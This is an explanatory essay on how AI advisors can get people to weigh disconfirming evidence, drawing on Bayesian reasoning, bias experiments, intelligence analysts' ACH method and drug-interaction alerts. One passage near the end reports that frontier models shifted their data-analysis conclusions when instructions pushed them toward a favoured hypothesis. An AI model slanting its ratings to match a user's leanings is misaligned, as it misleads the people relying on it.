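# Designing AI advisors that make people take disconfirming evidence seriously

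## Disconfirming evidence and how to measure its effect

An AI advisor gives information or advice to a person who makes the final decision. Its users may be doctors, fact-checkers, intelligence analysts or ordinary people using a chatbot. Much of an advisor's value lies in cases where the user is about to make a mistake. The advisor then has to present disconfirming evidence, which is information that is more likely if a rival view is true than if the user's current view is true. People often seek, read and weigh evidence in ways that favour what they already believe, which psychologists call confirmation bias. They also show automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output without giving enough weight to contrary information. An advisor's design can weaken or strengthen these biases.

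Suppose a psychologist reads a new patient's file and concludes that the patient can safely wait for an ordinary appointment. This is the first judgment, the answer a person gives before seeing the advisor's contribution. A triage system processes the same file, recommends an urgent appointment, and points to two entries. One mentions poor sleep, which is weak evidence because patients often sleep badly whether or not their case is urgent. The other records a recent emergency admission, which is diagnostic evidence because its likelihood differs strongly between the rival hypotheses. Intelligence analysts have a matrix method built on this distinction.

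Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, gave mental-health professionals and psychology students triage cases with recommendations from a mock AI system. Participants trusted and accepted the recommendations more when these matched their own initial diagnoses. Those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical when the recommendations differed from their own judgment.

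Evidence can also count against the advisor's own conclusion. If the psychologist accepts the urgent recommendation and then learns that the emergency admission was for a broken wrist, the new fact counts against a view the psychologist took from the advisor. Confirmation bias and automation bias then both favor keeping that view. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Confirmation Bias*, where participants who were shown a language model's answers and allowed to check online became more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones. An advisor that contradicts its user supplies the contrary evidence, but when the advisor is wrong, that evidence has to come from elsewhere, or the advisor has to present the case against its own answer.

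### How far a disagreement should move someone

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief. With H for the user's view and E for the evidence, its odds form is:

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

The left side is the odds on the view after the evidence. The right side is the odds before the evidence multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which measures how diagnostic the evidence is. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 means the evidence counts against the view.

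Suppose the psychologist is 80% sure that the patient can wait, which is odds of 4 to 1. The advisor chooses between two recommendations, is right 75% of the time whichever one is correct, and makes errors independently of the psychologist. It therefore disagrees 25% of the time when the psychologist is right and 75% of the time when the psychologist is wrong. If the advisor disagrees, the likelihood ratio is 1/3, the odds fall from 4 to 4/3, and the psychologist should now be about 57% sure. If the advisor is right 90% of the time, the ratio is 1/9, the odds fall to 4/9, and the psychologist's confidence should drop to about 31%.

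Only the 90% advisor should change the psychologist's answer. For someone who starts at 80%, the tipping point is an advisor that is right 80% of the time. Taking evidence seriously therefore need not mean switching: a user who goes from 80% to 57% has given the disagreement its full weight and still gives the same answer. (The same arithmetic explains why most warnings about rare dangers are false alarms.)

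Agreement from the 75% advisor would raise the odds to 12 to 1, or about 92%. So even someone who reasons perfectly will accept advice that matches their first judgment more readily than advice that contradicts it. Confirmation bias would produce the pattern that Bashkirova and Krpan report, but some of it would appear without any bias. The test for bias is whether people discount contrary advice by more than its reliability warrants.

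A smaller change of belief can still change what a person does. In a review of research on biased readings of evidence, MacCoun (1998) separated the probability that someone gives to a hypothesis from the standard of proof for acting on it. In a simple model the threshold is

p* = u(FP) / [u(FN) + u(FP)]

where u(FP) is the person's aversion to a false positive and u(FN) the aversion to a false negative. If the psychologist thinks it twice as bad to leave an urgent patient waiting as to book an unnecessary urgent appointment, the threshold for booking one is 1/3. Before the advice the chance that the case is urgent stood at 20%, below the threshold. After a disagreement from the 75% advisor it stands at 43%, and the psychologist should book the urgent appointment while still thinking that the patient can probably wait. MacCoun adds a limit. Different thresholds can justify different verdicts,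 but they cannot justify different readings of how diagnostic the same evidence is.

These calculations assumed independent errors, but an advisor that learned from the past decisions of similar clinicians will tend to miss the same patients they do. Suppose the psychologist judges 800 of 1,000 files correctly and the advisor judges 750 correctly. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 350 files and the psychologist is right on 200 of those, the 57% from before. If the advisor instead errs on half of the 200 files that the psychologist gets wrong, with the same overall accuracy, they disagree on 250 files and the psychologist is right on 150 of those, or 60%. The shared errors have a larger effect on the reliability of agreement. When both give the same answer, it is correct 87% of the time instead of 92%.

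The effect on disagreements reverses with the more accurate advisor. Suppose it errs on 100 files and 80 of those are among the psychologist's own mistakes. The two disagree on only 140 files, and the psychologist is right on 20 of them, or 14%, compared with 31% when their errors were independent. Shared errors make agreement less reassuring, and they make the party that is more accurate overall more likely to be right in a disagreement. A user who knows only the advisor's average accuracy cannot work out how much weight to give a disagreement.

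### Two experiments on contrary evidence

The best-known demonstration that people depart from this standard is an experiment on capital punishment by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), reported in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with firm, consistent views, 24 for the death penalty and 24 against. Each participant read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it does not. For each study, participants first read only the result and rated how their views had changed. They then read a description of the method and criticisms of it, rated the study's quality and persuasiveness, and rated their change of view again. The researchers varied the order of the studies and which research method went with which result. All the scales ran from −8 to 8.

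The averages below come from the reanalysis by Guess and Coppock (2020). For changes in attitude, positive numbers mean a move towards supporting the death penalty.

| | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| How convincing: study finding deterrence | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| How convincing: study finding none | −1.8 | 0.1 |
| Attitude change after the bare result: deterrence | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Attitude change after the bare result: none | −0.7 | −0.9 |
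| Attitude change after details and criticisms: deterrence | 0.8 | −0.9 |
| Attitude change after details and criticisms: none | 0.7 | −0.8 |

Each camp rated the study on its own side as more convincing and of higher quality, which Lord and his co-authors called biased assimilation. They also concluded that mixed evidence drives people further apart, because by the end supporters reported having moved 1.5 points towards the death penalty and opponents 1.7 points away from it. But the rows for the bare results show that both camps moved in the direction of the finding. They diverged only after reading the details and criticisms, which gave them reasons to reject an unwelcome study.

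*A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) reports two experiments in which people spent longer on arguments that clashed with their beliefs, searched harder for refutations, and then judged those arguments weaker. Ditto and Lopez found the same asymmetry outside politics, in an experiment that MacCoun describes. Students who tested positive for a fictitious enzyme linked to disease were more than twice as likely to repeat the test as students who tested negative.

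Biased assimilation has held up well, but polarization has not. Guess and Coppock gave the materials from the 1979 experiment to 118 people online and, using the original analysis, got nearly the same results. They object, however, that the experiment had no control group, since everyone read the same mixture of evidence, and that participants reported their own change of attitude. When Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to different amounts of evidence for and against, both supporters and opponents moved in the direction of the evidence they received. They add that no replication found polarization when it measured attitudes before and after instead of asking people how far they had moved. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that genuine polarization occurs, but infrequently.

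People can think a study is poor and still move some way towards its conclusion, a point that Guess and Coppock take from Gerber and Green's *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias* (1999). This is encouraging for the designer of an advisor, because it suggests that contrary evidence will usually move people the right way, though perhaps not far enough. A user's complaints about the evidence are therefore a poor measure of its effect.

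*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports that two ways of getting people to consider the opposite of what they believed both corrected bias more than an instruction to be as fair and unbiased as possible. One was an explicit instruction to consider the opposite, and the other was to use materials that made the opposite possibility more salient. The two experiments, with 150 participants, examined how people take in new evidence about social issues and how they test their impressions of someone's personality. The researchers argued that bias comes largely from a failure to think of possibilities that conflict with one's present belief, and that an appeal to fairness does not bring those possibilities to mind.

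*Critical Thinking Education and Debiasing* (Kenyon and Beaulac, 2014) describes considering alternatives as the most effective debiasing strategy in the literature, but extremely difficult for people to do on their own. Biased people have trouble thinking of plausible alternatives, and people who merely ask themselves whether they are being fair can end up more convinced than before. In the successful experiments, someone else supplied the prompt, which an AI advisor could also do. But Axt and To (2024), in *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, list greater uncertainty as one mechanism for the technique, and a prompt that makes everyone less sure will weaken people's confidence in correct beliefs as well as mistaken ones.

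The capital-punishment experiment could not have detected such damage. The two studies it gave participants were made up and reached opposite conclusions, so a participant whose view changed more was not necessarily closer to the truth. Researchers need questions with known answers to find out whether contrary evidence helps.

### The four combinations

On such questions the user's first judgment is right or wrong, and so is the advisor. Take 100 yes-or-no cases, a user who is right on 70 of them and an independent advisor that is right on 80:

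| | Advisor right | Advisor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User right at first | 56 cases: they agree | 14 cases: a change of answer is a harmful switch |
| User wrong at first | 24 cases: a change of answer is a helpful switch | 6 cases: they agree on the wrong answer |

A switch is helpful if it replaces a wrong first judgment with a right final one, and harmful if it does the reverse. On yes-or-no questions, the person and the advisor disagree only in the cells with 14 and 24 cases. With three or more possible answers, they can also disagree when both are wrong, and then switching to the advisor's answer does not improve accuracy.

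This example compares three ways the same advisor could present its disagreements. The figures are invented, and the user keeps their first judgment whenever the advisor agrees with it.

| Presentation | Helpful switches (of 24) | Harmful switches (of 14) | Final answers right | Final agreement with advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet note | 6 (25%) | 1 (7%) | 75 | 69 |
| Insistent warning | 17 (71%) | 12 (86%) | 75 | 91 |
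| Warning with evidence the user can check | 22 (92%) | 7 (50%) | 85 | 91 |

Average accuracy is the same for the quiet note and the insistent warning, even though the note leaves most mistakes uncorrected and the warning makes people abandon most of the correct judgments it contradicts. The rate of agreement is the same for both kinds of warning, even though one leads to ten more right answers. Raw counts of switches are also misleading, because an advisor that is more accurate than its user creates more opportunities for helpful switches than for harmful ones. A user who tossed a coin at every disagreement would make about 12 helpful switches and 7 harmful ones, and would also finish at 75. Comparing the two percentages in each row is more informative, because people who weigh the evidence change their minds more often when the contrary advice is right than when it is wrong. Under the insistent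 warning, people change their minds more often when the advice is wrong.

Over-reliance means doing worse with the advisor than without it on the cases where the advisor is wrong. Alone, the user gets 14 of those 20 cases right, compared with 13 with the quiet note, 7 with the checkable evidence and 2 with the insistent warning. Under-reliance means staying wrong on cases where the advisor is right, which happens 18 times with the quiet note, twice with the checkable evidence and 7 times with the insistent warning. *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making* (Tian, Amin and Yin, 2026) defines over-reliance more loosely, as following incorrect AI predictions. That definition also counts the 6 cases in which the user would have been wrong without the advisor.

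Reducing over-reliance on an AI advisor can increase under-reliance. Tian and colleagues tested a system that looks for flaws in the user's own argument and questions the user about them. In a task predicting house prices, it reduced over-reliance compared with more conventional AI support, but it could also increase under-reliance and mental effort. Measuring only average accuracy would have missed this trade-off.

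To count switches, researchers must record each person's first judgment before showing them the advisor's contribution. If that isn't possible, they can compare people who have the advisor with a control group who do not. Over-reliance then appears as a gap in accuracy between the groups on the cases the advisor gets wrong. But this comparison can't count individual switches, because helpful and harmful ones offset each other in the group averages.

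Counting switches also misses changes in confidence that don't change the answer, such as the psychologist's move from 80% to 57%. To measure these changes, researchers ask for probabilities, as Recchia and colleagues did before and after their participants saw the model's answer. They can then check calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. About 57% of the judgments a person holds with 57% confidence should be correct. But calibration alone is easy to achieve. Someone who answers "50%" to every item on a long list of statements, half of them true, is perfectly calibrated but hasn't distinguished the true statements from the false ones.

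The Brier score also measures how well people tell true from false. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability of an outcome and o is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and always saying 50% gives a score of 0.25. Suppose the psychologist disagrees with the independent 75% advisor many times, always starting at 80%. The psychologist is right in 57% of these disagreements. Staying at 80% gives an average score of about 0.30, and moving to 57% gives about 0.24. The psychologist's answers stay the same, and so does their accuracy, but their probabilities improve. This improvement is only on average. In the cases where the psychologist was right, the score worsens from 0.04 to 0.18.

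### What experiments with AI advice have found on average

Most experiments report a coarser measure, which is how well people perform with the AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. It reports differences in average performance as Hedges' g, which is measured in standard deviations. The combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23 (interval 0.07 to 0.39). On average the AI helped people, but leaving each task to whichever of the two was better at it would have produced better results still.

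In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, as the user of an AI advisor does. On tasks where people chose among fixed options, the combination of person and AI did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.27. On tasks where people created something, the combination did better by 0.19, but this gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Relative skill mattered more. When people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, and when the AI alone was better, the combination trailed it by 0.54.

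One of the pooled experiments shows the contrast using the same interface and an equally accurate AI for both tasks. People alone were right 55% of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the machine. If so, users are worst at weighing contrary advice on the tasks where they most need it. This remains a hypothesis because final accuracy does not show who changed their answers on which cases.

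The 2024 figures are a historical baseline. Most of the systems tested were not generative AI, and results varied widely between experiments. Recchia and colleagues point out that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall gain or loss compared with the better of the two.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their analysis for generative AI only, using AI agents to search the literature and extract the numbers. By October 26, 2026, they had 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new to the analysis. People working with AI beat people alone by 0.53 (interval 0.45 to 0.61). In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, they fell short of the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35 (interval 0.18 to 0.52). More capable AI has not closed this gap. A stronger advisor raises the standard that the pair has to meet, and a user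 loses more by rejecting its correct advice.

The two analyses differ on explanations. In the earlier set of experiments, neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence significantly affected the results. In the newer set, people improved more over working alone when the AI gave an explanation. That comparison is exploratory, and the experiments with explanations may differ from the others in other ways. The higher average could also mean either that explanations helped people reject wrong advice or only that they made people more willing to accept all advice.

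## Analysis of Competing Hypotheses in intelligence work

Intelligence analysts have to choose between rival explanations using incomplete evidence, some of which an adversary may have planted. One source behind the US-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 was an informant code-named Curveball, who invented a story about working as a chemical engineer on Iraq's biological weapons. The invasion and the attacks of September 11, 2001 led to official reviews of what had gone wrong, and to reforms meant to reduce bias in analysts' judgments. Since 2004, US law has required intelligence agencies to use structured analytic techniques, which were previously optional. These are set procedures, such as devil's advocacy, for writing down and questioning hypotheses, evidence and assumptions. Britain and other Western countries made similar reforms.

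Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) is one of the best known of these techniques. Richards Heuer of the CIA devised it and explained it in a chapter of the same name in a 1999 book. In Heuer's account, most analysts begin with the answer they suspect is right, check whether the available information supports it, and stop looking if it does. This can easily mislead them, because much of the information that supports their answer would fit other answers equally well. In ACH, analysts compare all the hypotheses with the same evidence and try to reject each one.

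### The eight steps

1. Identify the possible hypotheses, preferably in a group of analysts with different backgrounds. More than about seven become unmanageable. A hypothesis that merely lacks support stays on the list until there is evidence against it.
2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each hypothesis. Include assumptions, and things that should have happened if a hypothesis were true but did not.
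3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item of evidence at a time and mark whether it is consistent with each hypothesis, inconsistent with it or irrelevant.
4. Reword, add or merge hypotheses where necessary. Remove evidence that does not help to tell them apart, but keep a record of it.
5. Work down the columns and try to reject hypotheses. The one with the fewest inconsistent items is probably the most likely.
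6. Find the few items that the conclusion depends on, and consider what would follow if they were wrong or deceptive.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not just the leading one.
8. Say in advance which future events would suggest that the conclusion is mistaken.

Heuer illustrates the matrix with invented evidence about whether Iraq would retaliate for the 1993 US bombing of its intelligence headquarters. A public statement by Saddam Hussein about his intentions has no diagnostic value, because he might say the same thing whatever he planned. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents abroad are diagnostic, because they are more likely if Iraq is preparing to retaliate.

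ACH assesses missing evidence in the same way. In 1998 US intelligence reported no indication that India would soon test nuclear weapons, and India then tested them. Heuer advises asking whether signs of a test would have been visible if India had been planning one. If India could hide its preparations, analysts were almost as likely to see no signs with a test coming as without one, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1. An analyst using ACH would have listed a concealed test as a separate hypothesis.

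The rule in step 5 comes from the idea that scientists make progress by refuting hypotheses. Supporting evidence cannot prove a hypothesis, because it may also fit the others, whereas one inconsistent item may be enough to reject it. Critics reply that this works for universal claims such as "all swans are white", which a single black swan refutes, but that intelligence hypotheses usually concern particular events, and one report rarely rules any of them out. Heuer calls the ranking by minuses rough and leaves the final decision to the analyst.

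### How counting can pick the wrong hypothesis

In this example two hypotheses start out equally likely, and the four items of evidence are independent once we know which hypothesis is true.

| Evidence | Likelihood under H1 | Likelihood under H2 | Counts against | Likelihood ratio, H1 to H2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | H1 | 0.8 |
| E2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | H1 | 0.8 |
| E3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | H1 | 0.8 |
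| E4 | 0.9 | 0.05 | H2 | 18 |

H1 has three minuses and H2 has one, so counting minuses favours H2. But by Bayes' rule, if the two start at even odds, the three weak items each multiply the odds on H1 by 0.8 and E4 multiplies them by 18. The result is about 9.2 to 1, which makes H1 about 90% likely. It would take 13 of the weak items to outweigh E4.

Heuer sometimes marks strong contrary evidence with a double minus, but here that only narrows the count to three against two. Step 4 helps more, because an analyst who decides that the three weak items barely distinguish the hypotheses can delete them, and H1 then wins. The answer depends on where the analyst draws the line between weak and useless evidence, and the method has no rule for that.

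Weighted versions of the method try to solve this problem. Analysts typically use software from the Palo Alto Research Center and rate each item of evidence as high, medium or low in credibility and in relevance. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) gives a scoring table that represents the software's method. An inconsistent item with high credibility adds 2 points against a hypothesis if its relevance is high, 1.5 if medium and 1 if low. A "very inconsistent" item adds twice as much, and consistent items add nothing.

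Suppose that all four items are highly credible and that E4 gets the maximum of 4 points. If the analyst rates the weak items' relevance as low, H1 has 3 points against it and H2 has 4, so H1 correctly ranks first. If the analyst rates it as medium, H1 has 4.5 points against it and H2 again ranks first, wrongly. For equally credible items, the largest penalty is only four times the smallest, while Bayes' rule gives E4 about 13 times the weight of a weak item.

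Heuer also suggested that analysts could write in each cell the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis were true. The chapter does not tell analysts to multiply these probabilities, but multiplying them down each column gives 0.0576 for H1 and 0.00625 for H2, the same odds of 9.2 to 1.

ACH also has no step for prior probabilities. If H1 had started at 5% instead of 50%, the same evidence would have left it at only 33%. The method doesn't account for overlapping evidence either. If all three weak items repeated a single informant's claim, they should count as one item, and H1 would be 94% likely, but the count would still be three against one. Karvetski and Mandel describe an experiment they ran with Irwin in which people using ACH tended to rate two perfectly correlated facts as if they were independent. Making the overlap more obvious strengthened this tendency.

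### Does ACH reduce bias?

*Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) describes an experiment later published in a journal (Lehner and colleagues, 2008). The participants were 24 employees of a research company, half of whom had experience in intelligence analysis. They considered three explanations for the 1989 explosion on the battleship USS Iowa: that a crewman rammed the powder bags in too hard, that static electricity set off the powder, or that a sailor planted a device. Everyone read 60 items of evidence in four rounds and divided 100 points among the explanations after each round. The 12 people using ACH filled in a matrix as they read, while the other 12 rated the evidence only at the end.

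The researchers arranged the evidence so that static electricity looked weakest at first and strongest by the end. On average, both groups still gave the most points to the ramming explanation after the last round. They measured confirmation bias by correlating people's confidence in each explanation with how strongly they thought the next round of evidence supported it. The correlation was 0.28 with ACH and 0.36 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among people without analysis experience, it was 0.19 with ACH and 0.77 without, but only five of them worked without ACH. Among experienced analysts, ACH made no detectable difference.

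Participants seldom mistook contrary evidence for support. Of 984 ratings of items the researchers considered diagnostic, only 14 went in the opposite direction from the researchers' own. The bias was in how much weight participants gave evidence they had read correctly. An advisor that only labels a fact as contrary may therefore change little, because its user already knows that and needs to know how strongly the fact counts. The experiment could not show whether ACH made people more accurate, since nobody has conclusively established what caused the explosion.

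A later experiment by Whitesmith, which Karvetski and Mandel cite, tested the version of ACH that the UK Cabinet Office taught to British intelligence staff. Participants judged a scenario adapted from the pre-war intelligence on Iraqi weapons. ACH did not significantly reduce confirmation bias or the effect of the order in which people read the evidence. The experiment had a 78% chance of detecting a large effect but only a 45% chance of detecting a medium one, so ACH may have had a modest benefit that the experiment did not detect.

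### A test with 50 analysts

Accuracy is easier to judge in a task where Bayes' rule gives the correct answer. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, report an experiment with 50 analysts at a UK intelligence organisation, with an average of 14 months' experience. The researchers randomly assigned 25 analysts to take the organisation's half-day ACH course and then use the method. The other 25 took the course after the experiment.

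The analysts had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew the tribes' shares of the population (5%, 20%, 30% and 45%), how common 12 characteristics were in each tribe, and which of these the man had. If the characteristics are independent, Bayes' rule gives the third tribe the highest probability, 46%, and the largest tribe the second highest, 31%.

| | With ACH | Without |
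|---|---|---|
| Took account of how diagnostic the evidence was | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Tested how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own earlier ratings | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

ACH changed how the analysts worked, but it did not help them find the right tribe. Only 5 of the 25 trained analysts followed the rule of counting only inconsistent evidence. Most added up the evidence on both sides, as the untrained analysts did.

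The analysts then stated a probability for each tribe and rated how useful each characteristic was. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami published these results separately in 2018. With ACH, the usefulness ratings correlated at 0.68 with how much each characteristic really helped to identify the tribe, compared with 0.17 without it. This is the best result for ACH in any of the experiments, because the matrix is meant to help analysts recognise diagnostic evidence. But the trained analysts' probabilities were not more accurate. Their average error against the Bayesian answers was 0.26, compared with 0.21 for the untrained group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

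The matrix may help analysts judge single items of evidence but not combine them. A person could judge the items, which ACH improved, and leave the combining to software, though this experiment did not test that arrangement.

### Recalibrating and averaging the analysts' judgments

The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, since the man belonged to exactly one tribe, but on average they added up to 177% with ACH and 154% without it. The researchers replaced each analyst's answers with the closest set that added up to 100%. Answers of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, for instance, became 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. Across all 50 analysts, this correction reduced the average error by 35%, from 0.23 to 0.15. Averaging the whole group's corrected answers reduced it to 0.09, 61% below the original error. Groups of only three analysts achieved most of the benefit of averaging.

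These gains are less impressive than they look. Someone who ignored the evidence and answered 25% for every tribe would have had an error of 0.135, slightly lower than the typical analyst's after correction. Averaging random answers reduced the error by a similar amount, but it didn't help put the tribes in the right order. Averaging more analysts steadily improved the order, which suggests that their answers contained some real information about which tribe was likelier.

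Both corrections are applied after the analysts have finished, so the analysts don't have to learn a new way of thinking. Using ACH beforehand may even reduce the benefit. In the experiment by Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, people acting as analysts gave probabilities before and after using ACH. Their combined judgments were more accurate before, and the gap grew with group size.

### Evidence from uncertain sources

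Real intelligence seldom comes with exact percentages, so Karvetski and Mandel used verbal probabilities instead. They gave 227 Canadian university graduates, none of them recruited as analysts, six cases in which a graffiti suspect was either a gang member or a street artist. In each case, a background check called one of these "likely" or "highly likely", and two informants had ratings such as "fairly reliable". Participants had already said what probability each phrase meant to them, so the researchers could work out what each person should have concluded given those probabilities.

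Both groups adjusted their probabilities far too little. By the participants' own readings of the evidence, their probabilities should have been an average of 33 percentage points away from 50%, but they were only 13 points away after being scaled to add up to 100%. ACH did not bring people closer to the Bayesian answers. It also made them slightly less consistent when they saw the same case with the two hypotheses swapped. The average discrepancy was 22 points with ACH and 18 without it, a difference on the edge of statistical significance.

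The ACH group also gave weight to evidence that deserved none. Even when participants had judged an informant's claim no better than a coin toss, they rated it in the matrix as favouring the hypothesis the informant asserted. Such claims had about a third of the effect of perfectly reliable ones. The matrix thus left participants too cautious about strong evidence and gave them another opportunity to count worthless evidence.

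### What defenders of the method can say

Supporters of ACH can object that these tasks are artificial. Dhami and colleagues reply that if the method doesn't help with a tidy problem, there is no reason to expect it to help with a messy one. That reply is less convincing for step 1, because participants in all the experiments above received a ready-made list of hypotheses. The results therefore give little evidence on whether ACH helps analysts think of an explanation they would otherwise have missed. In a small study of 27 junior engineers, those using ACH did not consistently produce more hypotheses than those using two other techniques.

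Another objection is that participants had too little training. Half a day, or a single slide in the graffiti experiment, may not be enough to learn an eight-step method, and most of the trained UK analysts did not follow its central rule. The results therefore apply to ACH as people practise it, and following the method more closely might work better or worse. But the half-day course was the organisation's own, and Dhami and colleagues also mention army intelligence officers who resisted using ACH even after training and repeated instructions.

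Heuer valued the audit trail as well as the answer. A matrix records what the analyst considered, so two analysts who disagree can find the cell where their judgments differ. This record is useful even if the method doesn't make analysts more accurate, but it has to reflect their reasoning. In the UK experiment, 9 of the 25 trained analysts reached conclusions that did not match their own matrices, and only one applied the scoring scale consistently. A reviewer could at least spot the mismatch and ask about it.

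It is also unclear whether analysts are biased enough to need the method. Two experiments published in 2024 used tasks in which the hypothesis with the most supporting evidence was not the one with the best overall balance of evidence. Among 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets, 66% chose as if they were weighing evidence on both sides, 19% as if they looked only at supporting evidence, and 15% as if they looked only at contrary evidence, as ACH recommends. Nearly all of those who weighed both kinds changed their choice when the credibility of the evidence changed, compared with only a third of those who relied on contrary evidence.

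If most analysts already weigh both sides, ACH has little bias to remove, and its counting rule may discard information they would have used. However, the Dutch study told participants which items were consistent with each hypothesis, so the study could not reveal the bias found in the battleship experiment, where people gave too little weight to contrary evidence.

The other 2024 experiment presented the same information to 161 university staff and students in different layouts. Most chose the hypothesis with more support when they saw ACH's usual matrix or plain text. But most chose the hypothesis with the better balance of evidence for and against it when the hypotheses ran down the side and the evidence across the top. If this result holds up, an advisor's designer could help people weigh disconfirming evidence just by swapping the matrix's rows and columns.

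### Language models as a source of hypotheses and ratings

Language models could take over work that people find hard, such as thinking of alternatives and rating dozens of items. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 988 cases from fields including medicine, finance and accident investigation. They removed the conclusions from documents by human experts and had each model propose hypotheses that investigators could test. Another model then compared the proposals in pairs, on criteria that included how well they fitted the facts and, where a case allowed several hypotheses, how much these differed from one another.

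Hypotheses from Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ranked above those taken from the experts' own documents. The models did not necessarily have more ideas than the experts, since finished reports often leave out explanations that their writers considered. The ranking measures how good the hypotheses looked to the judging model, not how often they included the correct explanation. Zhong and colleagues also instructed the models to use structured techniques, including ACH. This improved the results of several weaker models but worsened those of other models, including one of the best.

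*Counter-Hypothesis Generation* (2026) tests a skill closer to considering the opposite, which is proposing a plausible new hypothesis when the facts change. It reports notable limitations even in advanced reasoning models. Its test set includes answers from OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, both released in 2025, so current models may do better.

Other systems fill in the matrix itself. With the workbench in *GroundWork* (2026), an analyst writes rival judgments, and a language model retrieves evidence and marks how each piece bears on each judgment. One demonstration compared two five-year forecasts about dependence on China for magnets. The matrix showed that most of the evidence described conditions common to both forecasts and so could not separate them. The deciding factor was how fast other countries could expand processing and manufacturing. An analyst who had seen only the evidence for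 one forecast might have thought that forecast was well supported. The demonstration did not measure whether analysts reach better conclusions with the tool.

Aperstein, Remez and Apartsin, in *Evidence Matrix Reasoning*, propose to automate the final choice as well. A language model lists signs that would distinguish the hypotheses, rates how strongly each sign points to each hypothesis, and looks for the signs in news articles. The score of hypothesis h is

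Score(h) = Σᵢ Σⱼ dⱼ × Aᵢⱼ × Iⱼₕ

where Aᵢⱼ is how clearly sign j appears in article i, and Iⱼₕ runs from −1 if the sign strongly contradicts the hypothesis to +1 if it strongly implies it. The weight dⱼ is the variance of a sign's ratings across the hypotheses, so a sign that fits all of them equally well counts for nothing.

This formula handles the earlier four-item example well. Suppose each weak item gets −0.5 for H1 and 0 for H2, while E4 gets +1 and −1. Each weak item then has a weight of 0.0625 and E4 has a weight of 1, so H1 wins easily. But the formula adds up articles, so ten reports that repeat one claim count ten times. It also picks a single hypothesis without giving a probability. The draft defines tests on geopolitical events, company earnings and prediction markets but does not yet give full results. It also cites the UK experiment as evidence that rigorous use of ACH reduces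 bias, but Dhami and colleagues found mixed effects on bias and no gain in accuracy.

A model that fills in the matrix can also pick up the analyst's leanings. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) reports tests of 14 frontier models on data analysis, under neutral instructions and under instructions that pushed towards a particular conclusion. The models most likely to be right under neutral instructions were often the most easily swayed. An analyst who mentions a favourite hypothesis may therefore get a matrix that favours it, with ratings that look independent. As a precaution, the analyst could have the model fill in the matrix twice, with the request slanted in opposite directions, and recheck by hand every cell that changes.

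## Drug-interaction alerts that doctors override

A doctor who gets a warning while ordering a drug has a few seconds to consider it, whereas an intelligence analyst may have days to fill in a matrix. In many hospitals and clinics, doctors enter prescriptions on a computer, and software compares each order with the patient's other drugs, allergies and test results. If the software finds a possible danger, it usually opens a pop-up window that the doctor must answer before going on. The order is the doctor's first judgment, and the alert presents disconfirming evidence while the doctor is acting on that judgment.

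Drug-interaction alerts warn that two drugs may be harmful together. For example, patients who take the blood thinner warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. Doctors can respond to an alert by changing the order, but they override most of these alerts and prescribe both drugs anyway.

### How many alerts doctors override

O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies and estimated that doctors override 79.8% of drug-interaction alerts (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). An earlier meta-analysis of 16 studies, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), estimated the rate at 90% (interval 85% to 95%) and found that it stayed high even where hospitals had greatly reduced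 the number of alerts. Rates in the newer review's individual studies ranged from 55% to 96%, so neither average is a reliable estimate for a particular hospital.

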